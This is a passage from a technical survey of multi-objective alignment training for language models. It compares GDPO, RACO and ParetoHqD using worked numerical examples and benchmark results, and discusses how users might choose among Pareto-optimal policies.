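| Tool use, Qwen2.5 1.5B | accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

On AIME, both methods made responses much shorter and lost some accuracy, though GDPO lost less than GRPO. Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate in 10 of 15 comparisons and GRPO in four, with one tie. GDPO's advantage is fairly consistent but often small. By mid-2026, other projects had adopted GDPO, including *Decomposer* and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

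However, GDPO does not resolve a direct conflict between rewards. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two responses earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. The normalised values are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) for the first reward and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) for the second, so with equal weights they cancel out and every advantage is zero, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would make the advantages nonzero.

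Normalising would also be a mistake for a vector learned with MOBT, because dividing each objective by its spread removes the information about how much that objective matters to the labeller.

#### RACO

RACO builds on direct preference optimisation, so it needs no separate reward model. Each objective has its own labels, so a response can be preferred for quality but not for brevity. At every step, each objective's gradient gives the change in the model's parameters that would improve that objective fastest. A simple baseline follows the weighted sum of the gradients.

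For example, take a model with only two parameters. Quality improves fastest in the direction (2, 0) and brevity in the direction (−1, 2). With weights of 80% and 20%, the weighted sum is (1.4, 0.4). We can estimate how a small step along this sum affects each objective by taking the dot product of the sum and that objective's direction. The result is 2.8 for quality and −0.6 for brevity, so brevity gets worse.

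RACO searches near the weighted sum for the step that maximizes the smallest gain across the objectives. If the correction to the weighted sum can be up to 40% of the sum's length, the best step is about (1.14, 0.92). Its effects are 2.3 on quality and 0.7 on brevity, so both improve.

The correction is a mixture of the two gradients, and it can favour the objective that the user cares about less. RACO therefore caps each objective's share at the user's weight for it. If the correction were 30% quality and 70% brevity, and the user's weight on brevity were 20%, the caps would reduce the shares to 30% and 20%, or 60% and 40% after rescaling.

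The researchers tested RACO on 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. People had judged the quality of the summaries, and the shorter summary in each pair automatically won on brevity. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was longer. If quality and length were unrelated, the figure would be about 50%, so the objectives conflicted only slightly more often than they would by chance.

RACO achieved better trade-offs than both the weighted sum of gradients and a second baseline called AMoPO. With 80% of the weight on quality, all three methods improved the quality score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only RACO also improved brevity.

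A second test used labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1 compared responses from models trained with RACO to responses from models trained with each baseline, giving priority to harmlessness. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the comparisons for every model and baseline. With less weight on helpfulness, it sometimes lost more often than it won, and its lowest win rate was 43%. Chen and colleagues attribute these losses to the judge's priority on harmlessness, because RACO gave up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness.

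Chen and colleagues also proved that any point RACO converges to is a stationary point of the weighted sum of the losses, meaning that no small change to the parameters gives a first-order improvement in that sum. RACO's better results must therefore come from taking a different path during training, which either leads to a better stationary point or makes more progress before training ends.

Calculating a gradient for each objective takes a lot of compute. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) describes earlier gradient-balancing methods as needing too much compute to be practical for models with billions of parameters. RACO handled two objectives on models of up to 8 billion parameters with eight high-end GPUs, but it would need more compute for more objectives.

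#### ParetoHqD

ParetoHqD changes the training data. It uses given reward models to score every response in a dataset, for example on helpfulness and harmlessness, and keeps the undominated responses. If there are too few, it adds the responses that are undominated among the rest, and repeats until it has enough.

The algorithm then represents the user's weights as a direction. If the scores run from 0 to 1 and the weights are 80% and 20%, it draws a line from the ideal point (1, 1) through (0.8, 0.2). Responses on this line are four times as far from the ideal score on the second objective as on the first. The algorithm fine-tunes a model on the responses closest to the line, generates new responses with several of the resulting models, and repeats the selection and training on the new responses.

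With equal weights, the line passes through (0.45, 0.45), so the method can select the balanced response that a weighted sum does not select. With two objectives, this line is also where the weighted shortfalls in Tchebycheff scalarisation are equal.

Gu and colleagues report that their algorithm outperforms five other methods on two alignment tasks. But the algorithm compares responses to different questions, so a harmless answer to an easy question can dominate the best possible answer to a dangerous one. The selected data may therefore contain few of the questions on which the objectives conflict.

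### Who picks the policy

Once training has produced several policies, a user can state how much weight to give each objective and receive the matching policy. Developers can train a separate policy for each set of weights, or a single policy that takes the weights as an input. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* considers a compromise, a small portfolio of policies that together serve users with many different weights.

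Stated weights do not always have the intended effect, even when the rewards are known exactly. Liu and colleagues tried to relax a length limit on a 7-billion-parameter model's responses by lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. The share of overlong AIME responses changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Staying under the limit was much easier than solving the problems, so the model learned to stay under it at all three weights. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

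Changing the reward itself worked better. When the model earned the length reward only for correct answers, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With this reward, lowering the length weight steadily relaxed the length limit. Because a short wrong answer earns nothing, the new reward puts correctness before length in a way that no weighted sum of the two original rewards can.

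Stated weights are even less reliable when the reward vector is learned, because its components may be mislabelled or combine several objectives. It is safer to show users sample trajectories from several policies on the learned Pareto front and let them choose. They would need to see several runs of each policy, because a single run can't show whether the policy balances speed and safety on every trip or favours speed on some trips and safety on others.
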